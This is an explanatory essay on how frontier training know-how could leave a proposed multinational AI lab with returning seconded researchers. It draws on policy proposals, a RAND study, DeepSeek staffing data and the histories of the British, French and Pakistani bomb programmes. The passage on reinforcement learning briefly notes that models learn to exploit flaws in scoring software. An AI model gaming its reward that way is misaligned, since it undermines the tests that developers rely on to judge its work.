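# How a multinational AI lab could stop training know-how leaving with its staff

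## What is a multinational AI lab, and what do its staff know when they leave?

A multinational AI lab is one that several governments found, fund and oversee together to build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. None is running yet, but researchers have proposed one, and in December 2026 seven European states announced something fairly close. Such a lab would need people who are in very short supply, and its member states would be an obvious place to borrow them from.

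Suppose a member state lends the lab a researcher from its national AI institute. For two years she works on training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. She helps choose the data, monitors the runs and responds when one fails, even at night. When the loan ends, she hands back her laptop, phone, badge and notebooks, the security office closes her accounts, and she flies home. A month later she is back at the institute, where her colleagues are planning a large training run of their own.

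A loan like this is called a secondment. The employee, or secondee, works for another organisation for a fixed time and then returns to the employer who sent her. Her home programme is the national effort she returns to, which could be a public institute like hers or a private company.

In an afternoon, she could write down some of what she has learned. The rest is tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a friend's face among a million others but cannot explain how. Similarly, our researcher might look at a graph of a model's errors during training and sense whether a spike will pass on its own or the run should be stopped. People learn this through practice and by sitting beside someone who can already do it. Know-how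 covers everything she has learned about building models, both the tacit part and the methods she could write down.

A secondee who takes home what she has learned is not committing espionage, because her government part-owns the lab and lent her openly, and everyone expected her to go back. A spy copies files or passes secrets to people with whom the lab never agreed to share them, and copying tends to leave traces that a security team can look for. The secondee carries what she knows in her head, so searching her luggage is pointless. She may well be breaking a promise of confidentiality if she explains an unpublished method to her colleagues at home, but it is hard to see what promise she has broken if she is just much better at her job than she was two years ago. An outside observer would struggle to tell these cases apart, and she may not always be sure which one she is in.

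### What the lab can lock up, recall or delete

Four kinds of thing in a frontier lab are worth protecting, and ordinary security works much better on some of them than on others.

| What the lab holds | Can the lab lock it up? | Can it recall it from a leaver? | Can it delete it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes, if no copy exists elsewhere | Its own copies only |
| Code and documents | Yes, but many staff need them daily | The files, though not the memory of them | Its own copies only |
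| Algorithmic insights | Only from people who have not yet learned them | No | No |
| Skill | No | No | No, though it fades without use |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model has too many for anyone to memorize, so a thief needs a storage device or a network connection, and a lab can guard both. If those protections fail, the stolen copy works as well as the original, and the lab cannot get it back.

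Code and documents include the software that runs the training, records of past experiments and internal write-ups of what worked. They are easier to smuggle than weights because they take up far less space, and far more people have to open them for their daily work. Unlike weights, they can also be read and remembered. A researcher who returns every page can still remember that the lab spent three months on a promising idea and got nowhere, so her home programme can avoid repeating the work.

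An algorithmic insight is a technique or design idea that materially improves an AI system and is not public. Some insights are short enough to describe in a paragraph, such as a better order in which to feed data to a model, and a competent team could start testing one like that the same week. The lab can control who learns an insight, but after that it has few if any technical controls and depends on people keeping quiet. They may only need to do so for a while, because an insight loses its value once somebody publishes it or a rival finds it independently.

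The lab cannot make even that first decision about skill. Staff acquire it by doing the work they were hired to do, and a lab that kept its researchers away from training runs would get little research from them. Skill is also the hardest of the four to cover in a contract, because nobody can list what it consists of.

### Two proposals for such a lab

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the more concrete of two recent designs. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite communications network from the 1960s. Its author calls it work in progress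 and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Ten per cent would go to countries that keep to the project's rules, and later joiners could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries would vote. China and Taiwan could join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

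The project would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting intellectual property. Forethought does not say who would employ the researchers. Presumably they would stay on the payroll of the winning company, in which case a Dutch or Korean secondee would be working inside a private, and probably American, firm.

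In its note, Forethought lists access to other countries' researchers among the reasons for the US to join, and suggests that those countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects if the US refused. If a government carried out this threat after a project had started, it would be calling home people who had already learned a good deal there.

Forethought's safeguards mostly protect files and machines. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI, and neither would stop researchers from leaving with what they remember.

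Another rule would affect her indirectly. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) unless the project approved and could check that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. She could therefore go home with everything she knows, but her home programme would need permission before using it on a training run above that limit. This would help as long as her government honoured the treaty. The draft treaty has no clause on when staff may leave, where they may work next or what they may pass on. Forethought lists "more actors, which could make infosecurity harder" among the drawbacks of an international project, but doesn't discuss how departing staff would add to the problem.

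*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different membership. The memo has 29 authors, several of them at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The lab's members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo doesn't list these countries, but its definition excludes the United States and China. Its figures show why the rest might want to combine. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them.

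Here the partnership would develop models itself, at a few core facilities. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer facilities than member states, because they think a frontier lab needs enough talented people in one place. To recruit that talent, the bridge powers would "call home" leading researchers with good salaries, substantial computing power and a mission they could believe in. As evidence that this could work, Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China.

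That figure is decent evidence of where prominent researchers come from, but much weaker evidence of how many people with frontier experience would move. It comes from a Google Scholar list of people tagged "machine learning" and includes anyone who meets either condition. It therefore counts a Canadian who moved to California fifteen years ago, and a distinguished theorist who has never worked on a large training run. Citations also measure only published work, while much of the knowledge a frontier lab needs is unpublished.

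Researchers who did move from American companies would bring know-how with them, which is a large part of why the partnership would want them. The plan therefore relies at the start on the same kind of movement that could later take know-how out of the lab. Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss what happens if a researcher the partnership has recruited home from California later leaves for a company in her own country or returns to her old employer.

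They also leave open who would employ the staff. Their discussion of salaries suggests that the partnership would hire people directly. But in a note on cost-sharing, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, they suggest that members could contribute "funding, compute infrastructure, data, or talent in calibrated amounts" and get access to the results in proportion. This is the closest either proposal comes to secondment, and a government that contributes staff as part of its share will probably want them back.

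They also note that frontier AI relies mainly on trade secrets and much less on patents, because leading labs avoid revealing crucial technical information. A patent holder can stop others from using an invention even after publishing it, but a trade secret is protected only while it stays secret. Much of what the partnership owned would therefore be algorithmic insight, which it could not take back from staff who left.

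Abecassis and colleagues want the founding agreement to cover the sharing of secrets that members develop together, and suggest that members could receive research findings regularly. This makes it harder to say what counts as a leak, because a secondee who takes home a finding their state is entitled to has only delivered it early. A state that contributes little and has little access could still learn far more than its share of the licensing rights would give it, if it has a secondee in the right team. The memo offers no rule for that case.

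### Does one exist today?

No multinational frontier lab was operating in early December 2026, though several recent agreements sound like one. Jones (2025), in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*, reported the launch of RAISE, a €107 million European Commission programme that gives companies and countries a hub for computing power, talent, funding and data for AI in science. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. The declaration sets up working groups, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which mentions no joint lab.

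The closest thing to a multinational AI lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement of 2 December 2026, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as its initiators. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* gives the fullest account of its structure. The states are preparing a consortium that would pool public computing power and be the shareholder of the lab, a non-profit European company. At the time of the launch, neither body existed and the lab had no director. The organisers expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

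It is less clear whether EFAI will be a *frontier* lab, and the press described it quite differently. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish report, describes an open-science lab that would go beyond today's large language models, for instance with models of the physical world. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) mentions only a public-private effort to foster start-ups.

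The planned computing power is probably a better guide to what EFAI could do than the labels. Libnanews reports that the seven states are considering 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI training, for five years. That is about 11,400 processors running day and night, less than half the 24,000 in Jupiter, a German supercomputer that a memo by Abecassis and colleagues lists among Europe's existing assets. At a rental price of two or three dollars an hour, a year's allowance would be worth $200–300 million. The same memo projects that one leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026. The private partners, the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, so the total will be higher. Even so, EFAI looks able to do original research in chosen areas but would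 have difficulty matching the largest general models.

Libnanews reports that the lab will recruit its own researchers and does not mention member states lending staff. The founders want open science but have not yet settled the terms on which the lab would publish its findings or models. If it publishes most of its methods, researchers who leave will take their skills with them but few secrets. The founders also hope new companies will form around results with commercial uses, and researchers who leave to start them would be serving that aim.

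## How much frontier training know-how can one person carry home?

One researcher could probably carry home enough know-how to save a competent programme months of failed experiments, but not enough to build a frontier model by herself or to rescue a programme that has no large computers. How much she could help depends largely on what she worked on and how much of it the programme's staff could already have read about.

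### What makes an insight easy to carry

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), is the most detailed study of how this kind of knowledge gets out. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had already published a similar study of model weights. The team consulted 20 experts, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and held longer interviews with eight. The experts judged how feasible various ways of obtaining an insight would be for five classes of adversary. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest is a leading state that can put 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into one operation.

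The experts considered former employees one of the few routes feasible for all five classes of adversary, including the amateur. An adversary who finds a former employee willing to talk doesn't need to break into anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that many former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

The panel was better qualified to judge how easily someone who leaves might talk than how useful what they said would be. Only one of its 20 members was an expert in AI research, while four worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on attacks that exploit people. The one example given of the former-employee route is also a poor guide to secondees. In 2025, American prosecutors accused a man of uploading a technology firm's files before he left to start a company. The alleged copying of files is little evidence of what someone can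 do from memory alone.

More useful for present purposes is a list of six characteristics that vary from one insight to the next. Four of them affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- **Size:** a new way of wording prompts fits into a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access:** some insights stay within a small team, but others are no use until many engineers know them.
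- **Medium:** an insight may exist in code, in documents, in people's heads or in all three at once.
- **Observability:** outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from how the finished model behaves.

The other two affect what an insight is worth to whoever gets it. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware, and shelf life is how long it stays useful.

A secondee already has access because the lab let her in, so what she can take home depends mainly on how large the know-how is and how well it transfers to other labs. She can easily take home a short idea that works on any model, but very little of a long pipeline written for one lab's computers, although she may remember how its parts fit together.

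Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. If they are right, a lab cannot rely on guarding a few large things to protect its most valuable insights. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which someone could give away in a phone call or at a party. This judgement rests on examples rather than measurement, and the example may slightly overstate the case. People remember the transformer partly because it is so neat, while hundreds of duller engineering improvements have no name and would take far longer to explain. Even after Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, other labs needed years of work and a great deal of computing power to turn the idea into anything like a modern chatbot.

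### What people learn only from someone who has done it

The classic evidence that some know-how can't be passed on over the phone comes from lasers. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and physicists elsewhere wanted one. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed their attempts to build it. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

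Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, usually through visits and telephone calls. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, somebody had gone to work at the other laboratory for a while. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

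Rivalry caused some of the trouble. One scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. But even a generous host could leave out what mattered, because he didn't know what it was. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried this found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

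Collins later described a more extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Russian scientists had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, but Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture rather than following formulae.

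Model training also involves skills of this sort, such as interpreting a spike in the loss, a measure of the model's errors. An engineer must decide whether to wait or to go back to a saved copy of the model and continue with different settings. Waiting too long wastes computing time, and so does going back when the spike would have passed on its own.

Another skill is choosing the data mixture, which is the proportion of code, scientific papers, web pages and other text in the training data. Teams test mixtures on small models because testing on large ones is too expensive, but some results that look excellent on a small model disappear on a large one. Someone who has seen this happen many times will be better at guessing which results will hold on a large model.

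Less of this know-how may be tacit than in laser-building, because software can be copied perfectly, while no two sets of electrodes are quite alike. Computers also record nearly everything that happens in a training run, so a newcomer can study the records of a loss spike in a way that nobody could study a spark in a laser tube. But practice is much harder to get. Anyone who had built the simpler kind of TEA laser before could build another in a few days. A frontier training run is so expensive that few people have worked on several, and a member state could hardly set one up as a training exercise. A secondment may be the only way for its researchers to get that practice.

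Collins's laser-builders also show why the lab should worry about a secondee's contact with its staff after she goes home. When a first attempt failed, the learners went back to the source laboratory with more questions, often by telephone. Eight of the twelve transfers needed no long stay. A returned secondee has friends at the lab who are used to answering her questions. A call to them about a training run that is going wrong might give her home programme more than anything she took back with her.

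### What eighteen months of reinforcement learning leaves in one head

Suppose a secondee has spent eighteen months in the lab's reinforcement learning team. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, software scores its attempts, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is a post-training method, which means it starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

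When an employee leaves, the lab can screen her and remind her of the confidentiality agreement she signed. Exit screening, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it, means searching for hardware, drives, printouts and photographs. It can't detect what she remembers, so the lab has to rely on the agreement for that. They regard such an agreement as a complement to technical controls, not a replacement for them. How much protection it gives depends on the kind of knowledge.

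She will remember some numbers: how many attempts the model makes at each problem, how large each adjustment to the weights should be, what proportion of the problems should be hard. She could type out perhaps a dozen of these on her first morning back, with one or two slightly wrong. The lab chose them for its own model, so her colleagues would still have to test nearby values, but they would know roughly where to start. A confidentiality agreement protects these numbers better than it protects anything else she knows, because the lab can list the settings in the contract and there is no doubt about whether she has disclosed one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy would reveal which person or group it came from. That might work for documents that people only read, but a researcher who has to train models with the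 recipe needs the correct one.

Methods are harder to protect. She might know a way to score legal advice, where there is no answer key, or a trick that stops the model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring software. Participants in the RAND workshop thought someone could pass on an insight in a 30-minute call. She may need less time than that, because researchers have published many reinforcement learning methods, her colleagues will have read about most of them, and she only has to tell them which one the lab uses. An agreement can forbid this, but to enforce it the lab would have to find out that she had done it, and then show that her colleagues had not picked the right paper themselves.

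Still, a secret that is easy to tell doesn't always get out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that people at quantitative trading firms had told him an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms kept their advantage. This evidence is second-hand and anecdotal, but it suggests that a short secret can survive if the people who know it have good enough reasons to keep quiet. A secondee has weaker reasons than a trader, because her permanent employer would benefit if she talked.

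Her negative results may be more valuable than her methods. Suppose her team tried forty ideas and six of them helped. Back home, the institute plans to test ten of the other thirty-four, and each test would occupy its whole cluster for two weeks. If she talks her colleagues out of all ten, she saves them twenty weeks of computing. An agreement could cover failed experiments, but a breach would be nearly impossible to detect, because it would leave no experiment for an inspector to find. She might not even feel that she was disclosing anything if she only said in a planning meeting that she didn't think an idea looked promising.

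This is risky for the home programme. Ideas often fail for local reasons, such as a bug or a model too small to benefit, so she could steer her colleagues away from something that would have worked for them.

Finally, she has judgement. When a model's scores suddenly jump, she reads its answers before celebrating, because she has seen models learn to exploit flaws in the scoring software. A contract can hardly cover this, or any other skill, but judgement also spreads slowly. Her colleagues will pick it up by working beside her, and if the go-betweens in Collins's study are any guide, someone who has only heard her explain it will not be able to teach it to others. For the first few months, the home programme has gained one unusually good researcher, who can only help with the work she joins herself.

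We can at least put an upper limit on how much her know-how could help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over eighteen months, that is a reduction by a factor of 2^(18/8), or nearly five. So if a home programme had missed every advance made while she was away, and then got all of them from her, it could reach the same performance with about a fifth of the computing power.

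The true figure would be much lower. She saw the work of one team, and the estimate covers progress across the whole field, including much that her colleagues could read about without her. It also stops in 2023, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning as labs do it now. Aschenbrenner gave a larger figure, arguing that stealing the American labs' secrets would be worth as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. But he was adding up several years of progress, at roughly a factor of three a year, and he had in mind a state that steals from whole laboratories. Nobody has measured what a single secondee can carry home, but it might save ten or twenty per cent in one part of the process, or considerably more if she was in the room for a real breakthrough.

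### What she would still need at home

Know-how produces nothing until a home programme puts it to use, whereas a thief can run stolen weights straight away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only if the recipient also has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. The same applies to a recipe that someone legitimately brings home in their memory.

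This affects some secondees much more than others. A colleague of hers might spend the same eighteen months keeping 50,000 processors working together through a long training run, then return to an institute that has 500. Most of the problems he has learned to solve will not arise there, and he may be unable to use his best skill until his government buys a bigger machine.

She is luckier, because post-training methods often need relatively little extra computing, and her institute can download and improve an openly released model instead of training a large one first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out this kind of insight as a concern, since even small teams can use it to make publicly available models more capable. But the largest labs now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too, so she could not reproduce their biggest runs. If a multinational lab ranked its secondees by how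 much their departure might harm it, post-training would deserve a higher place than its computing bill suggests.

Even so, she has left a lot behind. At the lab she had thousands of tasks for the model to practise on, software to score its attempts, and a system that restarted failed jobs overnight. She also had a colleague who understood the parts she didn't. At home she would have to rebuild the tools with people who have never seen them working. Knowing what the finished tools should look like helps, but rebuilding them could easily take her most of a year.

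A government could get around some of this by lending several people. If one secondee worked on data, another on the early stages of training and a third on reinforcement learning, each would come home knowing part of the process, and together they could answer questions that none of them could answer alone. They would also know whom to ask. The lab should therefore consider what a member state's secondees know between them, as well as what each one knows.

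The best-documented test of how much returning researchers matter is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks in early 2025. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. Only 24% had ever had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there. One would expect more of them to have trained in the United States if frontier know-how could only travel inside people.

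A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A company can evidently get close to the frontier with mostly domestically trained staff.

But eighty of the researchers had some American affiliation, and on average their work had attracted more citations than that of any other group. Most of them are now in China. The study also identifies a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Only ten of them, about a third, had purely Chinese careers, compared with more than half of the wider group, so experience abroad seems to have been more common in the key team than among the company's researchers as a whole.

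Neither finding shows what anybody brought home. An American affiliation could mean a master's degree or a year as a visitor as easily as a job on a large training run, and these researchers may have been the strongest candidates wherever they had studied. To know whether the returners made the difference, we would need to know how DeepSeek would have done without them.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out the earlier research and the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The final run may have been cheap partly because DeepSeek had already paid to find out what to put in it. A returning secondee could reduce the cost of such experiments by telling her colleagues which ones to skip, but she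 couldn't do much about the cost of hardware.

### How much of it is already public?

A secondee has less to reveal when the field publishes more. By this standard, she would have had little to reveal before about 2022. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate algorithmic insights with several pages of techniques for designing, training and running models, nearly all from published papers. The examples include the standard ways of training a model on human preferences, and the finding that many developers had built models too large for the amount of data they used. Any of these would once have been worth secretly taking from a lab, but a student can now look them up.

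Some developers have also published records of the problems they met in training. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, its attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3, together with the logbook of the training run. Meta's engineers recorded hardware failures, restarts and periods when the loss rose, along with what they tried and whether it helped. These entries are close to what a secondee would learn on a night shift, but they are old. The run used about a thousand processors, and the model did not go through the kind of reinforcement learning that frontier labs now rely on.

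The leading companies have become much more secretive. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness in 2024 that they had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected the gap between public and private knowledge to widen. He underestimated how much would still come out. DeepSeek has described its main models in a series of papers, which a home programme can study for free. But a paper on a successful model mostly records what worked and seldom lists everything that didn't.

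Physicists had the same complaint about the early articles on the TEA laser. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should show that you had built the laser but not enable anyone else to build one. Later articles were much better. One gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and the manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to build a laser from it still began by telephoning the authors to check that the measurements were right.

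A returned secondee can take that call for her own institute. Her colleagues will also know what to ask her, because they will have read the papers and noticed where the explanations stop. Several of Collins's physicists protected their secrets by answering only the questions that visitors thought to ask. She would find it hard to do the same with people she works with every day, who have their own training run to finish.

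## What happened when scientists went home from earlier nuclear projects?

Britain, France and Pakistan each built an atomic bomb with help from scientists who had returned from working on a classified project abroad. It still took each country years. The returning scientists gave their countries a much bigger head start on the kinds of work they had personally done abroad than on the rest of the project.

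A bomb programme must produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and design and build a weapon around it. Producing the material takes up most of the money. During the Second World War, the American-led Manhattan Project made the material at large industrial plants and designed the weapons at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Of the scientists who went home, the British knew about the weapon and the French about the material. Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan had seen a later method of enriching uranium, which means concentrating the rare kind that bombs use.

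### Britain wrote a manual from memory

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, traced how bomb-building spread from country to country in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They relied on Margaret Gowing's histories for Britain. MacKenzie reprinted the study with small changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Just over twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, spread across most of its divisions, and several were central to the work. James Tuck first suggested explosive lenses, shaped charges that focus a blast inwards. The Nagasaki bomb depended on them. William Penney later ran Britain's project. Klaus Fuchs knew the bomb design in detail and was secretly passing it to the Soviet Union.

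The British scientists had to leave their written records behind under the agreement with the Americans, so they helped compile a working manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who unlike his colleagues had also taken papers, was the most useful contributor because spying had given him good reason to remember everything.

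The two countries kept helping each other for a short time. The Nuclear Museum records that in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Penney to come back and help the Americans develop more powerful weapons. Then Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended the collaboration. When Britain started building its bomb in 1947, Penney's team could not telephone the source laboratory for help the way the laser-builders Collins studied had done.

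The manual described the components of a bomb well, and the veterans could list them clearly and explain the principle. They were far less sure how to make the parts. They remembered some tricks for handling plutonium, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was sketchy, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. They also had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were on file in New Mexico.

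They ran into trouble even with explosive lenses, which they understood well and felt confident about. The castings shrank unevenly as they set, and nobody found a way to stop it, so the team filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. Trials did not reassure them that the imperfections were small enough until the summer of 1952, a few months before the test.

By then they were no longer building a copy. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon on board, so they wanted to finish assembling theirs in flight. This forced Penney to change the heart of the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again the following year. Each change took them further from anything the veterans had seen work. The same could happen to a returning AI researcher if her institute used different chips or wanted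 a model for a different purpose.

Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It was intended as a copy of the American bomb, but it took five years, longer than the original. In 1944 planners had expected a post-war atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

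The veterans may still have made a difference. Britain faced further obstacles, since other parts of the state were reluctant to release skilled staff and it had less to spend on fissile material than the United States had had. Without the veterans, Britain might have taken even longer, or wasted money on several designs at once. But the veterans had hoped to skip the laborious part, and they mostly had to repeat it.

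### France brought home the chemistry

The French scientists who took part in the wartime project worked on producing fissile material. Several, including the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, spent the war at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Goldschmidt worked on extracting plutonium from uranium that had been through a reactor. After the war he did the same work for France's new atomic energy commission, and in 1949 his group separated the country's first few milligrams of plutonium.

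Four years was fairly quick for a country recovering from occupation, as one would expect from someone repeating a job he had already done. However, none of the returning French scientists had designed a weapon, so they could help France make plutonium, but somebody else would have to learn how to turn it into a bomb.

France was slow to start a weapons project because political opposition was strong and many people thought that only a superpower could build a nuclear weapon. According to MacKenzie, the British test of 1952 undermined that belief. The government committed itself in 1954 and set up two research centres the next year, one for nuclear materials and one for explosives. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled over the next two years. France exploded its first device in the Sahara in February 1960. MacKenzie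 and Spinardi found no evidence that it had tried to copy an earlier weapon, though its history is less well documented than Britain's.

Counting from 1955, France took five years. Britain, with a team of people who had been at Los Alamos, had also taken five. The dates that MacKenzie gives for the first five nuclear powers allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Weapons programme began | First test | Years | Staff who had worked on an earlier bomb design? | Detailed earlier design to work from? |
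| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes, from spies |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes, from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No, only fragments |

Britain, the only country with veterans of another country's bomb design, was no faster than France and slower than the Soviet Union, which had stolen papers but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. Five cases prove very little. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, and China was much poorer. France started eight years after Britain, when more had been published and French plutonium work was well under way. The starting dates are also partly a matter of judgement. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that twenty returning scientists save a country many years on a project that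 needs thousands of people.

Knowing that a bomb could be built may have helped as much as the veterans' know-how. The British test showed the French that a middling power could afford one, without any veteran revealing anything. AI labs give others the same kind of encouragement whenever they release a model that does something new.

The scientists' know-how also led to a bomb only where a government wanted one. Canada hosted the Montreal laboratory, where Canadian scientists learned plutonium chemistry alongside the French, but its government decided against building a bomb and has never built one.

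### Khan took the drawings too

Of the three cases, Khan's is the closest to that of a multinational lab, and also to ordinary theft. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany enriched uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones.

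Part of Khan's job was translating technical documents, including some about a newer German machine. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, taking centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. He soon had his own laboratory there.

A. Q. Khan was a spy. No government had lent him to Urenco, and none of Urenco's members had agreed to share its technology with Pakistan, so searching his luggage would have made sense.

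It is difficult to say how much Khan owed to the documents and how much to his training. The designs meant Pakistan did not have to invent a centrifuge, and the list showed where to buy what it needed. But somebody had to understand the drawings, choose the right metals and notice when a part was wrong, and a metallurgist who had spent three years around the European machines was well placed to do that. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal of intelligence studies, Dennis relies on press reports for his account and accepts that Pakistan seems to have learned enrichment through Khan's time at Urenco.

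Even with all of this, Pakistan needed most of a decade after his return to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Building the weapon itself was a separate problem. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete design that it had already tested. MacKenzie cites one official's account that the Pakistanis still took several years to master it. Dennis thinks the design did little to speed them up, because they had to learn for themselves what the Chinese designers already knew.

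Khan later offered to sell Libya everything it needed to make nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya would have had better documents and equipment than Pakistan started with, but it had no one like Khan to lead the work and far fewer engineers.

A multinational lab should therefore worry more about a home programme getting both a person and a set of files than about it getting either alone. Suppose the programme obtained some of the lab's training code, perhaps years ago, and nobody can get it to run properly. A returning secondee who worked with that code every day could explain it without bringing home any documents. She might also know which contractors supply the lab's training data and which of them are any good. That knowledge would hardly feel secret to her, but Pakistan found a similar list of suppliers very useful.

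### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, to some extent, be uninvented. The physics has been in textbooks for decades, but designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, which dies out if nobody practises it and passes it on. In their view, after a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country with all the old documents would have to reinvent much of the work.

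Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned a friend against joining Los Alamos, because assembling a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of their work was engineering that nobody had expected to be difficult.

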